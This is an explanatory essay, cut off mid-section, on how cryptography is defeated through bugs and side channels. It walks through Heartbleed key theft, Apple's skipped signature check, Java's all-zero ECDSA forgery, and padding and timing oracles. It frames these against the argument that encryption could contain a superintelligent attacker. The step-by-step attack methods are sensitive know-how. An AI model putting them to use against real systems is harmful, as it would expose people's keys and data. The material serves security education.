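# How cryptography is defeated through implementation flaws and side channels, and what that means for limits on a superintelligent attacker

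## What cryptography promises and what the promise leaves out

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret, detect tampering and establish who sent what. Bank transfers, software updates and private messages all rely on it. The algorithms are public, and their security depends on keeping a number, the key, secret. An attacker without the key faces a mathematical problem that no one has publicly shown how to solve in feasible time.

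Attackers have still obtained keys, read encrypted messages and forged signatures many times, mostly without solving that problem. Some found a mistake in a program, and others timed a computation or guessed a key that a faulty generator had produced. Such an attack is called a *bypass* because it yields the key, the plaintext (the readable message) or a forgery without solving the hard problem at its intended size. Bypasses matter for everyday security and for the AI safety question of whether encryption could hold back an attacker far more intelligent than any person.

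### The algorithms

In symmetric encryption, sender and receiver hold the same key. The usual choice is AES, a cipher that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted after a public competition. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies versions with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, all of which encrypt data in 128-bit blocks. NIST (2023) reissued the standard with edits to the text but no technical changes to the algorithm.

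Public-key cryptography lets two parties communicate securely even if they have never met and share no key. In RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in the 1970s, the owner of a key picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. The owner keeps private a second exponent d, which is easy to compute from e, p and q. Anyone can encrypt a number x by computing x^e mod n, the remainder when x^e is divided by n, and the owner recovers x by raising the result to the power d and again taking the remainder. For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77, and the exponents can be e = 7 and d = 43. The message 2 is encrypted as 2^7 mod 77 = 51 and decrypted as 51^43 mod 77 = 2. To sign the message 2, the owner uses the private exponent to compute 2^43 mod 77 = 30, and anyone can check the signature by computing 30^7 mod 77 = 2. Anyone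 who factors 77 can compute d, and can then decrypt and sign messages as the owner does. Real systems use values of n with at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and first hash the message or pad it into a fixed format.

Elliptic-curve signatures do the same job with shorter keys. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get another. Everyone uses the same starting point G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody has published a feasible way to get d back from Q on a well-chosen curve of the usual size. To sign with ECDSA, the standard scheme, the owner hashes the message (condenses it to a number h of fixed length) and draws a fresh random number k. The signature consists of r, the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and s = (h + rd)/k, where all the arithmetic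 is modulo the number of distinct multiples of G. Anyone can check the signature by computing (h/s)G + (r/s)Q, which equals kG if the signature is genuine, and confirming that its horizontal coordinate is r. The number k is a *nonce*, a number for one-time use, and it must stay secret too, because anyone who learns it can solve the equation for d.

Key exchange can use the same curves. Two parties choose private numbers a and b, send each other aG and bG, and both compute abG. An eavesdropper who sees only aG and bG cannot feasibly compute abG.

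TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, combines these parts. In version 1.3 (Rescorla 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*), the browser and server first exchange key shares such as aG and bG and derive a secret from them. The server then sends a certificate, in which an authority vouches for its public key, and signs the whole exchange so far with the matching private key. From then on, AES or a similar cipher protects the traffic. Rescorla assumes an attacker who completely controls the network but should still learn little beyond the length and timing of the messages.

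### Hard problems and proofs

The simplest attack on AES is to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 trials a second, the search would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or roughly 10^13 years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. That rate is faster than any current supercomputer could manage, since the largest perform on the order of 10^18 simple arithmetic operations a second and testing a key takes many operations. A million machines testing keys at that rate would still need about ten million years. Doubling the length of the key typically doubles the work of encrypting and squares the work of searching, as Shamir points out in *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken*.

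Nobody has proved, though, that an attacker must try every key, so a faster method might exist. A *hardness assumption* is the unproven belief that a particular mathematical problem cannot be solved in feasible time. For RSA the problem is essentially factoring, and for elliptic curves it is recovering d from dG. (A large enough quantum computer could solve both, but nobody has announced one.) Cryptographers believe these assumptions because many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed to find one, which is decent evidence but well short of proof.

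Estimates of how hard a cryptographic problem is to solve have been wrong before. *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) retells one example. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100, through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, for factoring a 129-digit number known as RSA-129, which they estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers with thousands of computers factored it in 1994, after mathematicians had found much faster methods. RSA survived because its users could move to longer numbers.

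A security proof ties the safety of a scheme to an assumption of this kind by showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the hard problem. A variant of RSA that Michael Rabin published in 1979 is a short example. It encrypts x as x^2 mod n. Anyone with a method for undoing this, which means finding square roots mod n, could factor n as follows.

1. Take n = 77, pick a number at random, say 9, and square it: 81 leaves remainder 4.
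2. Give the 4 to the root-finding method. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave remainder 4, namely 2, 9, 68 and 75.
3. The method receives only the 4, which carries no information about the choice of 9, so half the time it returns 2 or 75. (If it returns 9 or 68, start again with another number.)
4. Subtract. If the answer was 2, then 9 − 2 = 7, and 7 divides 77. If it was 75, then 75 − 9 = 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77.

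If factoring is hard, so is recovering messages from Rabin's cipher. No one has proved the same for RSA, and breaking RSA might conceivably be easier than factoring.

Proofs of this sort are always conditional. According to the lecture slides *modeling the security of cryptography part 1 secret key*, no known technique can prove outright that AES encryption, key exchange, public-key signatures or most of the rest of modern cryptography is secure. A proof can show that one scheme is secure if another is, for example that a particular way of authenticating messages with AES is secure if a particular way of encrypting with AES is secure. A cryptanalyst can still look for an attack on the encryption, an error in the proof, or an attack outside the security model.

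The model is the list of what the attacker can see and do. In Rabin's case the attacker sees n and the encrypted message. If he can also send numbers of his choosing to the owner's machine and read the decrypted results, the machine takes the place of the root-finding method in the proof. He squares 9 modulo 77, sends the result, 4, and gets back 2, which lets him factor 77. The attack follows the same steps as the proof and doesn't require a fast way to factor. A system that answers an attacker's chosen queries, and so reveals something about a secret, is called an *oracle*.

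Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and they use theoretical cryptography as a model for safety guarantees against a superintelligent adversary. By this argument, a superintelligence could not solve a problem that is too hard for any feasible computation, so it could not read a well-encrypted file any more than a person could.

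### Outside the model

Shamir calls the usual model a black box. In it, the attacker always has the encrypted text, sometimes has matching plaintext, and cannot see what happens inside. But a real cipher runs as a program on a machine alongside other programs, and most proofs don't account for that.

In *Hard and Not-necessarily-hard Problems in Cryptography*, Gutmann estimates that a large operating system contains one to two million bugs, based on a typical industry figure of twenty bugs per thousand lines of code. He offers this only as an order of magnitude. Most of those bugs presumably don't affect security, but a single bug in the wrong place can be enough to compromise it.

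The definition of AES doesn't include the physical properties of the machines that run it. Computations take time and draw current, and memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power. Shamir recounts how researchers used this last property against encrypted laptops in 2008. They cooled a sleeping laptop's memory with freezing spray, restarted the machine from their own small system, copied the memory and searched the copy for the AES key. Some bits had decayed, but AES expands a 128-bit key into ten related subkeys of the same length, and the researchers used this redundancy to correct the errors.

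Keys usually come from a random number generator, and the figure of 10^13 years depends on all 2^128 keys being equally likely. If a defective generator can produce only 2^32 different keys, a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in 72 minutes. Such a key is 128 bits long but has only 32 bits of *entropy*, the measure of its unpredictability. TLS also sends some random numbers unencrypted, and Rescorla warns that if the generator is broken, an attacker may be able to use those numbers to work out the generator's internal state and predict the secret keys.

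Servers also reply to faulty messages. If the reply depends on what went wrong during decryption, each reply reveals a little about the plaintext, and the server becomes an oracle, which is weaker than Rabin's decrypting machine but sometimes sufficient. For this reason, TLS 1.3 uses a single alert for all decryption errors. Apart from a few such features, Rescorla leaves defence against side channels to the algorithms' implementers, and concedes that TLS "cannot prevent many common security mistakes".

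Gutmann complains that designers prove a protocol secure inside a model of their own making, while attackers "don't even know that the XYZ model exists". This is a little unfair, because cryptographers can widen their models and have done so. The standard models for public-key encryption now let the attacker submit messages for decryption, which is the power that breaks Rabin's scheme. But someone has to think of a power before adding it to a model, and some powers are outside what a mathematician would model. Bellovin (1996), in *Is Encryption Unbreakable?*, listed insecure operating systems, tampered hardware and bribed janitors among the ways around a cipher, and thought procedural failings were probably the most serious threat.

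### Where cryptanalysis ends

An *implementation flaw* is an error in the code or hardware that carries out an algorithm. For example, one misplaced line of code can make a browser skip checking a certificate's signature. The browser will then accept any forgery, even though the signature algorithm is sound.

A *side channel* is physical or system behaviour, such as running time or power use, that leaks information about a secret. A program can have one even if it computes every answer correctly. For example, an RSA device computes x^d mod n, where d is the private key, by squaring and multiplying. If d = 25, which is 11001 in binary, the device starts with x for the leading 1. For each further digit it squares, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by x. The sequence is square, multiply, square, square, square, multiply. Someone who can tell a squaring from a multiplication in the device's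 power consumption can read off the remaining digits, 1, 0, 0, 1, and so recover the key.

*Cryptanalysis* is the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of the algorithm. The volunteers who factored RSA-129 were doing cryptanalysis.

Some cryptographers use that last word more broadly, and *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* (Schneier, 1999) describes how its meaning widened. Schneier wrote that before the first side-channel attacks, researchers in the open community had not thought of using anything other than the plaintext and the ciphertext. Later attacks used timing, power consumption, radiation, faults induced in smart cards, systems' responses to errors, and weak key generators. One researcher defeated RSA in a common message format "without breaking RSA". When Schneier told an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that a sneaky attack of this sort was cheating, the man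 looked at him as if he had "just arrived from Neptune". The narrower sense is more useful for judging limits, because a defender can close a side channel by changing the code or the chip, while a weakness in the mathematics affects every correct implementation.

In his June 2003 lecture for the 2002 Turing Award, Shamir said, "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Kabay reports that Shamir knew of no major security failure in which attackers had relied on heavy cryptanalysis, since they usually had much easier methods. In his slides, which Financial Cryptography reproduced in *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004), Shamir also warned researchers that indirect attacks can defeat a provably secure system.

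This is the judgement of a well-placed observer, but he gave no count. An agency that had broken a cipher would keep quiet about it, though the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA offer some check on this. Threatpost, in *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*, takes them as evidence for Shamir's rule, because they describe the NSA working to subvert standards and get around encryption even though it has perhaps more cryptographers than any other organisation. Older cases are harder to classify. Shamir counts the breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War as a triumph of mathematical cryptanalysis, whereas Bellovin attributes it largely to German operators' errors.

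"Typically" also allows exceptions, and at least one came to light after the lecture. The makers of Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012, had forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting a mathematical weakness in the hash function MD5. Academics had published the first MD5 collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same hash, in 2004.

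## Leaked memory and skipped checks

On 7 April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to run TLS, announced that anyone who connected to an affected server could read parts of its memory. OpenSSL (2014) attributed the flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, to "a missing bounds check", meaning that the program never compared a length with the amount of data it had.

### A heartbeat with the wrong length

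A heartbeat is a small message that one end of a TLS connection sends to check that the other end is still there. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) describes its four parts: one byte for the message type, two bytes for the payload's length, the payload, and at least sixteen bytes of random padding. The receiver sends the payload back with its own padding.

Suppose the payload is the word "bird". An honest request gives its length as 4 and gets "bird" back. A dishonest request contains the same four letters but gives the length as 500. A vulnerable server handled it like this:

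1. It read the type and the claimed length, 500.
2. It set aside enough memory for a reply with a 500-byte payload.
3. It copied 500 bytes into the reply, starting at the "b" of "bird".
4. It sent the reply.

Only four of those bytes are payload. The other 496 are whatever came next in the server's memory. Two bytes can express a length of up to 65,535, so a single reply could contain about 64 KB. CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* warned that an attacker could repeat the request until he had what he wanted. A malicious server could also use the flaw to read the memory of a program that connected to it. OpenSSL's developers fixed the flaw by making the program compare the two lengths and discard any request whose stated length is greater than its actual length.

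Heartbleed is a *memory-safety error*, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for the data, or keeps using memory it has already released. OpenSSL's developers wrote it in C, which leaves such checks to the programmer. A memory-safe language would have blocked the copy in step 3. Writing out of bounds is often worse than reading, since it can let an attacker run their own code. According to Durumeric and colleagues, OpenSSL had documented six flaws that allowed this in the thirteen years before Heartbleed, along with eight that leaked information, two of which exposed private keys. Two of these flaws came from weaknesses in a protocol, and the rest came from implementation errors.

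Memory-safety errors occur in all kinds of software, but they matter more in a cryptographic library because the keys are in the same memory.

### How the private key got out

The content of a reply depended on how the server arranged its memory. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, explained this in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014). A program keeps incoming requests and keys in a region of memory called the heap. When it finishes with part of the heap, it marks that part as free but usually leaves the contents in place. The bytes after a new request therefore often came from earlier visitors' requests and could include their passwords or the cookies that kept them logged in.

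Cloudflare's engineers doubted that the server's private key would turn up there too. Their web server, nginx, loads the key at startup, which puts the key at a low memory address. Requests arrive later and are stored at higher addresses, and Heartbleed reads only upwards from the request. The engineers searched gigabytes of replies without finding a key and concluded that stealing one from most nginx servers was extremely hard and probably impossible. To test this, they set up a vulnerable server on 11 April and invited the public to steal its key.

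The first correct answer came about nine hours later, from a software engineer named Fedor Indutny. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that Indutny had sent at least 2.5 million requests, and that Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre succeeded soon afterwards with around 100,000. At 64 KB a reply, Mattila could have received at most about 7 GB of data. Two more people recovered the key the next day. Cloudflare had rebooted the server on the day of the challenge, and Sullivan thought this might have helped the attackers by leaving the key in memory that the program later reused.

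The company then traced where OpenSSL put its secrets and gave a fuller explanation in *Searching for The Prime Suspect*. An RSA server computes faster using the two primes p and q, so OpenSSL keeps them in memory. OpenSSL made a second, lasting copy of both when it handled its first request. It also left fragments and temporary copies elsewhere, because when it needed more room for a number, it moved the number and freed the old space without erasing it. The engineers had been right about where nginx loaded the key, but they had not accounted for the copies.

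Finding a prime among the leaked bytes was simple, because checking whether a number divides the server's public number n takes a single division, however hard n is to factor. The server's n was 2,048 bits long, so each prime took up 128 bytes. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* describes how some contestants treated each block of 128 bytes as a number and tried dividing n by it. With the earlier toy key, n = 77, an attacker who sees the numbers 12, 30, 7 and 51 in leaked memory finds that only 7 divides 77. The other prime is 77/7 = 11, and from the two primes he can compute the private exponent, 43.

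One researcher needed only part of a prime to factor n, using a method developed by Don Coppersmith. The method is mathematical, but it solves a much easier problem than the one RSA depends on, so the attack is still a bypass.

### Patches without new keys

Durumeric and colleagues measured how many servers had the flaw and how their operators responded. To test for it without reading the servers' memory, they sent heartbeats with a claimed length of zero and no payload or padding. The standard requires a server to discard such a message, but vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered it with padding.

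Their first scan came two days after the announcement, when many large sites had already installed the fix, so they estimated indirectly that between 24% and 55% of popular HTTPS sites had been vulnerable. Among the million most popular websites, 60% of those offering HTTPS (web traffic over TLS) supported heartbeats, and 91% of these ran server software known to use the affected library, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit relies on OpenSSL having gained heartbeats in the same release as versions 1.1 and 1.2 of TLS. About 33% of the sites in an earlier survey supported one of those versions, and 73% of these ran affected software. At least 44 of the top 100 sites had been vulnerable. The faulty code had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years before a Google employee, Neel Mehta, found it in March 2014. A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently within two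 weeks.

Another researcher's scan, 22 hours after the announcement, found only five of the top 100 sites still vulnerable, and all 100 had the fix within 48 hours. Across the top million, the vulnerable share of HTTPS sites fell from 11.5% on 9 April to 3.1% on 4 June, with most of the drop in the first two weeks. The true figures were probably a little higher, because a bug in the scanner made it record a server as safe when a test timed out.

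Installing the fix stopped the leak but did not protect sites whose keys had already leaked. A careful owner would also generate a new key pair, get a certificate for it and have the old one revoked, since a thief with the old key could otherwise keep impersonating the site. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the fix within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Among those that replaced them, 19% revoked the old certificate, and 14% gained nothing because they reused the old private key.

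Those sites had been slow to begin with, so the figures may make the web as a whole look worse than it was. A second set of measurements suggests they are roughly accurate. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that three weeks after the announcement, owners had yet to replace over 73% of vulnerable certificates and to revoke over 87%.

A stolen key could expose old conversations as well as new ones. In one common form of TLS at the time, the browser chose a secret and sent it to the server encrypted with the server's public RSA key. Anyone who had recorded the traffic and later got the private key could decrypt all of it. Connections that each use a fresh key exchange prevent this and are said to have *forward secrecy*. Only 44% of the connections that Durumeric and colleagues observed in May 2014 had it.

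It is unclear how many keys thieves took. Traffic records from four networks contained no attempt to use the flaw before the announcement, though they covered only certain months. The first recorded attempt came about 21 hours after the announcement. By the end of April, the researchers had seen attempts from 692 machines, some of which belonged to services that tested websites for the flaw. In the worst Bitcoin theft they found, attackers took 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from twelve customers of the site BTCJam whose login details had leaked.

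### A check that always passes

Unlike Heartbleed, which exposed a secret, some errors let an attacker succeed without one. For example, a program that skips a signature check will accept an attacker who has no key. The key's owner can't prevent this, even if they stored the key perfectly, because the fault is in someone else's software.

Apple's iPhones and Macs had an error of this kind until February 2014. In the versions of TLS then in use, a server that exchanged fresh keys signed its key share with the private key belonging to its certificate. The certificate is public and anyone can copy it, so the signature was the only evidence that the server was the one the certificate named. Simplified, Apple's code for checking it looked like this:

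```
if (hashing the random numbers fails)  goto fail;
if (hashing the key share fails)       goto fail;

goto fail;
if (the signature is wrong)            goto fail;
fail: return the result of the last step
```

The instruction "goto fail" jumps to the last line. The first two lines run it only if something has gone wrong. The third line is a stray duplicate with no condition, so the program always jumped from there to the end and never checked the signature. It reported success because the last step it had completed, hashing the key share, had succeeded.

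An attacker between a user and a bank could therefore send the user the bank's real certificate with his own key share, signed with any key or not signed at all. He could then read and alter everything that followed. *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, points out that the fault affected only certain kinds of connection, but that this gave users little protection. For example, Apple used a different, correct function for TLS 1.2, but the attacker could choose an older version if the user's device still accepted it. Chrome and Firefox were safe on the same machines because they used another library.

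Langley also considered why nobody had caught the error. Two widely used compilers gave no warning about the unreachable code, even with the option that is supposed to turn on all warnings. A test could have found it, but only with a purpose-built server that sent bad signatures, because servers that sent valid signatures worked normally. Langley set up such a server so that people could check whether their devices were affected. Bellovin, in *Goto Fail* (2014), asked whether someone had inserted the line on purpose, but Langley believed it was a mistake.

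Apple's update protected users who installed it from this attack, and websites did not have to replace their keys because the attack did not involve the keys. Heartbleed, in contrast, required more work after the fix. However, no update could undo an earlier interception. A password typed into a fake bank page was compromised, just as if it had been read from a server's memory.

### Why Java accepted zeros

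The signature check in Java, a programming language common in business software, did run, but an attacker could make it pass without a key. To check an ECDSA signature (r, s), the verifier computes the point

(h/s)G + (r/s)Q

from the message's hash h and the signer's public key Q, and accepts the signature if the point's horizontal coordinate equals r. Neil Madden, a security architect at the software company ForgeRock, discovered in November 2021 that recent versions of Java accepted a signature in which r and s were both zero.

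Dividing by zero didn't stop the program because of how Java carried out the division. The arithmetic is modulo n, the number of distinct multiples of G, so dividing by s means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by s. If n = 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. As Madden explains in *CVE-2022-21449* (2022), Java found inverses by raising s to the power n − 2, a shortcut that works when n is prime. For s = 3 this gives 3^5 = 243, which leaves the correct remainder, 5. Zero has no inverse, but the shortcut still returns 0^5 = 0.

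With r = s = 0, the check then went as follows.

1. Java computed 1/s as 0.
2. It multiplied h by 0 and r by 0, so both h/s and r/s became 0.
3. The point was therefore 0G + 0Q. This is the "point at infinity", which plays the part of zero when one adds points on the curve and has no real horizontal coordinate.
4. Java's code gave 0 as its coordinate anyway.
5. It compared this 0 with r, found them equal and accepted the signature.

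The message enters the calculation only through h and the signer's identity only through Q, and the zeros cancel both. The same blank signature was therefore valid for every message and every public key, regardless of key length.

The ECDSA standard guards against this. Its first step rejects any signature unless r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1. The upper limit matters because n is equivalent to 0 modulo n. A later step rejects the point at infinity. Java's developers had left out both checks, and either one would have stopped the forgery.

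Attackers could use the flaw to forge some certificates, as well as the signed tokens that websites use to confirm a login and the responses of hardware security keys. OpenJDK (2022), the project that develops Java's open-source version, rated its severity 7.5 out of 10, while ForgeRock, which sells login software, rated it 10. Madden reported the flaw to Oracle, Java's owner, on the day he found it, and the fix came out five months later, in April 2022.

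The flaw was fairly new, dating from Java 15, when developers rewrote the C++ elliptic-curve code in Java. Madden acknowledges that the change probably improved memory safety, since Java checks every access to memory and C++ does not. But the old code had handled zeros correctly. A memory-safe language would have prevented Heartbleed, but it doesn't stop a programmer from leaving out a step of the mathematics.

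An ordinary test would not have revealed the omission either. Such a test checks that a genuine signature passes, and genuine signatures did pass in Java, just as honest servers had passed Apple's check. The tester also has to try signatures that should fail. Google had already published a collection of such cases, Project Wycheproof, which exposed the bug immediately when Madden ran it on Java 17. Böck (2022), in *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check*, also found it notable that nobody had caught the flaw earlier.

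Other libraries have also omitted range checks. ECDSA libraries from the company Stark Bank had a similar fault in 2021. *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes running the same tests on elliptic, a JavaScript library. Its code for another signature scheme, EdDSA, never checked that s was smaller than n. An attacker who has a valid signature can add n to s, which leaves the remainder modulo n unchanged, to get a second valid signature on the same message. He can't sign a message of his own choosing, so this is much less serious than the Java flaw. It can still cause trouble in systems whose members must all agree on which signatures are valid, because correct software rejects the altered signature while elliptic accepts it.

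## Servers that reveal whether a message decrypts correctly

Heartbleed, Apple's stray line and Java's zeros all departed from a standard, but a server that follows its standard exactly can still leak plaintext if it reacts differently to well-formed and badly formed messages. An attacker who can't decrypt a message can alter it, send it to the server and observe the reaction. Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) showed that a few thousand such trials are enough, whatever the cipher, to read a block of text encrypted in CBC mode, which many internet standards then used.

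### Blocks and padding

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a program has to cut a longer message into blocks. In CBC mode (cipher block chaining), the sender combines each block with the encrypted block before it, so that identical blocks of text don't produce identical encrypted blocks. The combining operation is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing with the same number twice restores the original. The receiver therefore recovers each block by computing

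plaintext = D(y) XOR previous encrypted block,

where y is the encrypted block and D is AES decryption with the secret key. For the first block, a separate starting value takes the place of the previous one.

Few messages fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. If one byte is missing, the sender adds a 1. If two are missing, the padding is 2, 2, and if three are missing it is 3, 3, 3. The receiver reads the last byte, checks that the right number of bytes have that value and removes them. If they don't, something has gone wrong, and most programmers would have the program report an error. (TLS counts from 0, so its three bytes of padding are 2, 2, 2, but this makes no difference to the attack.)

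An attacker can see and alter the encrypted blocks in transit. Flipping bits in one block garbles that block's plaintext, but it also flips the same bits in the next block's plaintext. The attacker can therefore control exactly how the next block's plaintext changes, even though he can't read it.

### Reading a block without the key

Suppose the attacker has intercepted an encrypted block y and wants the last byte of its plaintext. The last byte of D(y) is 83, which he doesn't know. The last byte of the encrypted block before y is 18, which he can see.

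1. He makes up a block r, puts it in front of y and sends the pair. The server computes D(y) XOR r and checks the padding.
2. He tries up to 256 values for the last byte of r. The server rejects nearly all of them, but when the byte is 82 it accepts, because 83 XOR 82 = 1, and a final 1 is valid padding.
3. He computes 82 XOR 1 = 83, which gives him the last byte of D(y).
4. He XORs this with the byte from the real message: 83 XOR 18 = 65, the code for the letter A.

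Occasionally the server accepts because the block ends in 2, 2 or some longer padding. The attacker can check for this by changing the second-to-last byte of r and querying the server again.

To get the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of r to 81, so that the server computes 83 XOR 81 = 2. He then varies the second-to-last byte until the server accepts, which means this byte is also 2. For the third byte, he aims to make the last three bytes all 3, and he continues this way to the start of the block.

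Recovering each byte takes at most 256 queries and 128 on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 queries, or about two seconds at a thousand queries a second. A search for a 128-bit key would have to cover 2^128 possibilities. A 256-bit key would not slow the attacker down, because the number of queries depends on the length of the message, not the key.

The attacker learns the plaintext but not the key. He needs the server's responses to decrypt each block, so he can read nothing more if it stops answering. The attack does not break AES itself. Vaudenay concluded that there can be "insecure standards which use unbroken cryptographic primitives". He also examined HCBC, a proposed replacement for CBC with a security proof, and found that the same kind of oracle would reveal part of its secret key. The proof was correct, but it did not cover attackers with access to such an oracle.

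### Why TLS held out for a while

TLS already used a *message authentication code*, or MAC, to detect altered messages. The sender computed this short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputed it to check the message. But the sender computed the tag first, then added the padding, then encrypted everything, so the receiver had to process the padding before it could check the tag. TLS 1.0 had one error for bad padding and another for a bad tag. According to ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), authentication should come after encryption, but TLS "famously did it the wrong way round".

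In TLS, either error ended the session and discarded its keys, so an attacker got only one guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of learning a byte. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent its padding errors unencrypted and usually continued the session, because setting up a new one was slow on a phone. Vaudenay's attack therefore worked directly on WTLS.

AlFardan and Paterson recount in *Lucky Thirteen* how researchers soon got around the limit on TLS. Canvel and colleagues observed that some programs log in again after a failure and send the same password at the same place in each new session, so an attacker can spread his guesses over many sessions. They also found that OpenSSL skipped the MAC check if the padding was wrong. Its error message then came back sooner, so the attacker could tell a padding error from a MAC error without reading the message.

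### A million messages against RSA

Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories found the same kind of leak in RSA in 1998. Before a browser encrypted its secret with RSA and sent it to the server, it put the secret in a format set by a standard called PKCS #1 v1.5. The formatted message consisted of a byte of 0, a byte of 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes, another byte of 0, and then the secret. In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, he assumed only that an attacker can send messages to the server and find out whether each one decrypts to something in this format.

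Anyone can multiply an RSA plaintext without seeing it, and his method relies on this. With the toy key n = 77 and e = 7, the message 2 encrypts to 51. The attacker picks a factor, say 3, encrypts it to get 3^7 mod 77 = 31, and multiplies the two ciphertexts to get 51 × 31 mod 77 = 41. This is the encryption of 6, three times the original message.

A number that begins with the bytes 0 and 2 lies in a narrow, known range. In a small example, n is 1003 (17 × 59), and a message is "well formed" if it is between 200 and 299. The secret message m is 250. The attacker knows that m is well formed, which leaves 100 possibilities. He multiplies the message by 4, and the server rejects the result because 1000 is out of range. He then multiplies it by 5, and the server accepts the result because 1250 leaves a remainder of 247 when divided by 1003.

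The attacker doesn't see the 247, but he knows that 5m lies between 1000 and 1495 and that its remainder after division by 1003 lies between 200 and 299. So 5m lies between 1203 and 1302, which puts m between 241 and 260. He then chooses larger multipliers, each time aiming to cut the remaining range roughly in half.

| Accepted multiplier | Remaining range for m |
|---|---|
| 5 | 241 to 260 |
| 13 | 247 to 254 |
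| 29 | 249 to 252 |
| 61 | 250 to 251 |

With a real key of 1,024 bits, a random multiplier produces a well-formed message only about once in 360,000 attempts. Bleichenbacher estimated that the whole attack would need about a million (2^20) queries. Nearly all of them are spent finding the first few well-formed messages, after which each halving takes only about a dozen. In his tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys on a server he simulated, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

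This attack doesn't reveal the private key either, but it lets the attacker forge the server's signature as well as read messages. The owner of an RSA key signs by raising a number to the private exponent d, and the attacker can get the result of that calculation for any number he chooses, as long as the server keeps answering his queries.

Bleichenbacher also analyzed SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. An SSL 3.0 server sent an alert if the format was wrong, before the client had to prove that it knew the secret. A colleague, Hal Finney, examined three SSL servers. One checked only the format, a second checked more but sent different alerts for different faults, and the third did not reveal whether the format was correct. Bleichenbacher warned that identical alerts might not be enough, since a server that stops at a format error replies sooner than one that goes on to verify a signature.

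### One error message, two running times

The repairs were meant to make failures look alike. For RSA, a server that found a badly formed message replaced it with a random secret and carried on. The handshake then failed at a later step, as it would for anyone who had sent a well-formed message without knowing its contents. For CBC, TLS 1.1 and 1.2 required servers to use a single error message and to check the MAC even if the padding was wrong, so that messages with valid and invalid padding would take about the same time to process.

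If the padding is invalid, the server can't tell where the message ends, so it doesn't know how many bytes to run through the MAC. The standards advised it to assume that there was no padding. They acknowledged that this would leave a small difference in timing, but said it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited variation in the time a server takes to compute the MAC. The MAC uses a hash function that processes 64 bytes at a time, so its running time rises in jumps. A message of up to 55 bytes takes four hashing steps, and one of 56 to 119 bytes takes five. TLS also puts a 13-byte header in front of the message before computing the MAC, which gave the attack its name, Lucky Thirteen. The attacker sends four blocks, 64 bytes in all, with the one he wants to read placed last. The server sets aside 20 bytes as the tag and hashes the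 header together with the rest.

| How the last block ends | Bytes in the MAC calculation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding | 64 − 20 + 13 = 57 | 5 |
| One byte of padding | 64 − 1 − 20 + 13 = 56 | 5 |
| Two or more bytes of padding | 55 or fewer | 4 |

A slightly faster reply therefore means that the last two bytes decrypted to valid padding, and the attacker can work out both, much as in Vaudenay's attack. Finding the right pair can take 2^16 guesses. The attacker then recovers the remaining bytes one at a time, with at most 256 guesses for each.

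The timing difference is less than a microsecond, so the attacker has to repeat each guess and compare the timings statistically. With 128 repetitions per guess, a block takes about 2^23 (8.4 million) sessions, which the researchers estimated would take 64 hours in their laboratory. They recovered single bytes but didn't run the full attack on TLS. They estimated that an attacker with a malicious script in the victim's browser could recover a login cookie at about 8,000 sessions per byte. The attacker would also need to be on the same local network as the server or very close to it. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) called the attack borderline practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS that doesn't end the session after an error, and more theoretical against TLS itself.

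I think the more telling detail is what people had believed beforehand.

Paterson and others had proved that this way of combining a MAC with CBC is secure if decryption doesn't reveal why a message failed, but real servers did reveal it. Another group had independently noticed the same timing difference and dismissed it as "too small to be measured over the network".

### Old versions as oracles

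*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) describes an attack on SSL 3.0 in which the reason for a failure doesn't matter. In SSL 3.0, only the last byte of the padding has a fixed value. The other padding bytes can be anything, and the MAC doesn't cover them.

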